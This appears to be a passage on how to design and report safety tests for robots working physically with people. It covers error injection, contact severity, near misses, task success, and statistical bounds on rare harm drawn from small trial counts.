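A test report should list the errors the testers introduced on purpose. Testing a robot only with cooperative people whose goals are on its list of possible goals doesn't show that it tolerates misreadings. Testers could remove the true goal from the list, have people change their minds halfway through, add noise to the force sensor, or set β (how rational the robot assumes people are) too high, and report the results for each type of error separately. An instrumented dummy can replace the person when an error could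 hurt someone.

A count of contacts doesn't show how severe they were. The eight bumped hands in Xu and colleagues' study, for example, could have been light touches or hard knocks. A report should give the peak force and pressure, the part of the body hit, and whether the person could pull away, since safety limits depend on all of these. It should also say how long the robot kept pushing.

Near misses are worth recording because they happen more often than injuries. If a robot unexpectedly comes within 5 cm of a person's hand in 30 of 1,000 independent trials, testers can estimate the true rate at roughly 2% to 4%. The same trials might produce no injuries, so injury counts alone could not show which of two robots is safer. Testers have to define a near miss before the test, because otherwise they could choose a definition that favors their robot.

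Tests also need to measure task success alongside harm. *MobileH2R* (2025), which trained mobile robots to take objects from people, found that policies trained only on a small set of real data often ran out of time. These robots seldom got close to the person, so they had fewer chances to make contact. The contact rate alone might have made them look safe.

When there are few trials, even a large difference between training methods may be due to chance. In *Cognition to Control* (2026), humanoid robots that had practised with simulated carriers helped a real person carry loads, with five trials per task. On one task, a robot succeeded in two of five trials with one training method and four of five with another. If the methods were equally good, the second would still come out ahead by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

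Claims about rare harm need far more evidence. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a harmless test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

| Trials without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm per trial |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 96 | 3.1% |
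| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation requires independent trials, and repeated trials with one person are not independent. The GenPHRI study had 96 physical trials, eight with each of 12 people. If all 96 had been harmless, the rate of harm for those 12 people would probably be low. But if the danger depends on a personal trait, such as a habit of jerking one's arm away, the study contains only 12 independent cases, and up to 22% of people could still have that trait.

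Collaborative robots commonly have to meet a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that a robot meets it, testers would need about 3 million hours without such a failure, equivalent to running 1,000 robots day and night for four months with people beside them. Thumm and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the rate of wrong predictions by the chance that a wrong prediction leads to dangerous contact. A report that uses this method should give the number of people and trials behind each factor, because an error in either one changes the final rate by the same proportion.
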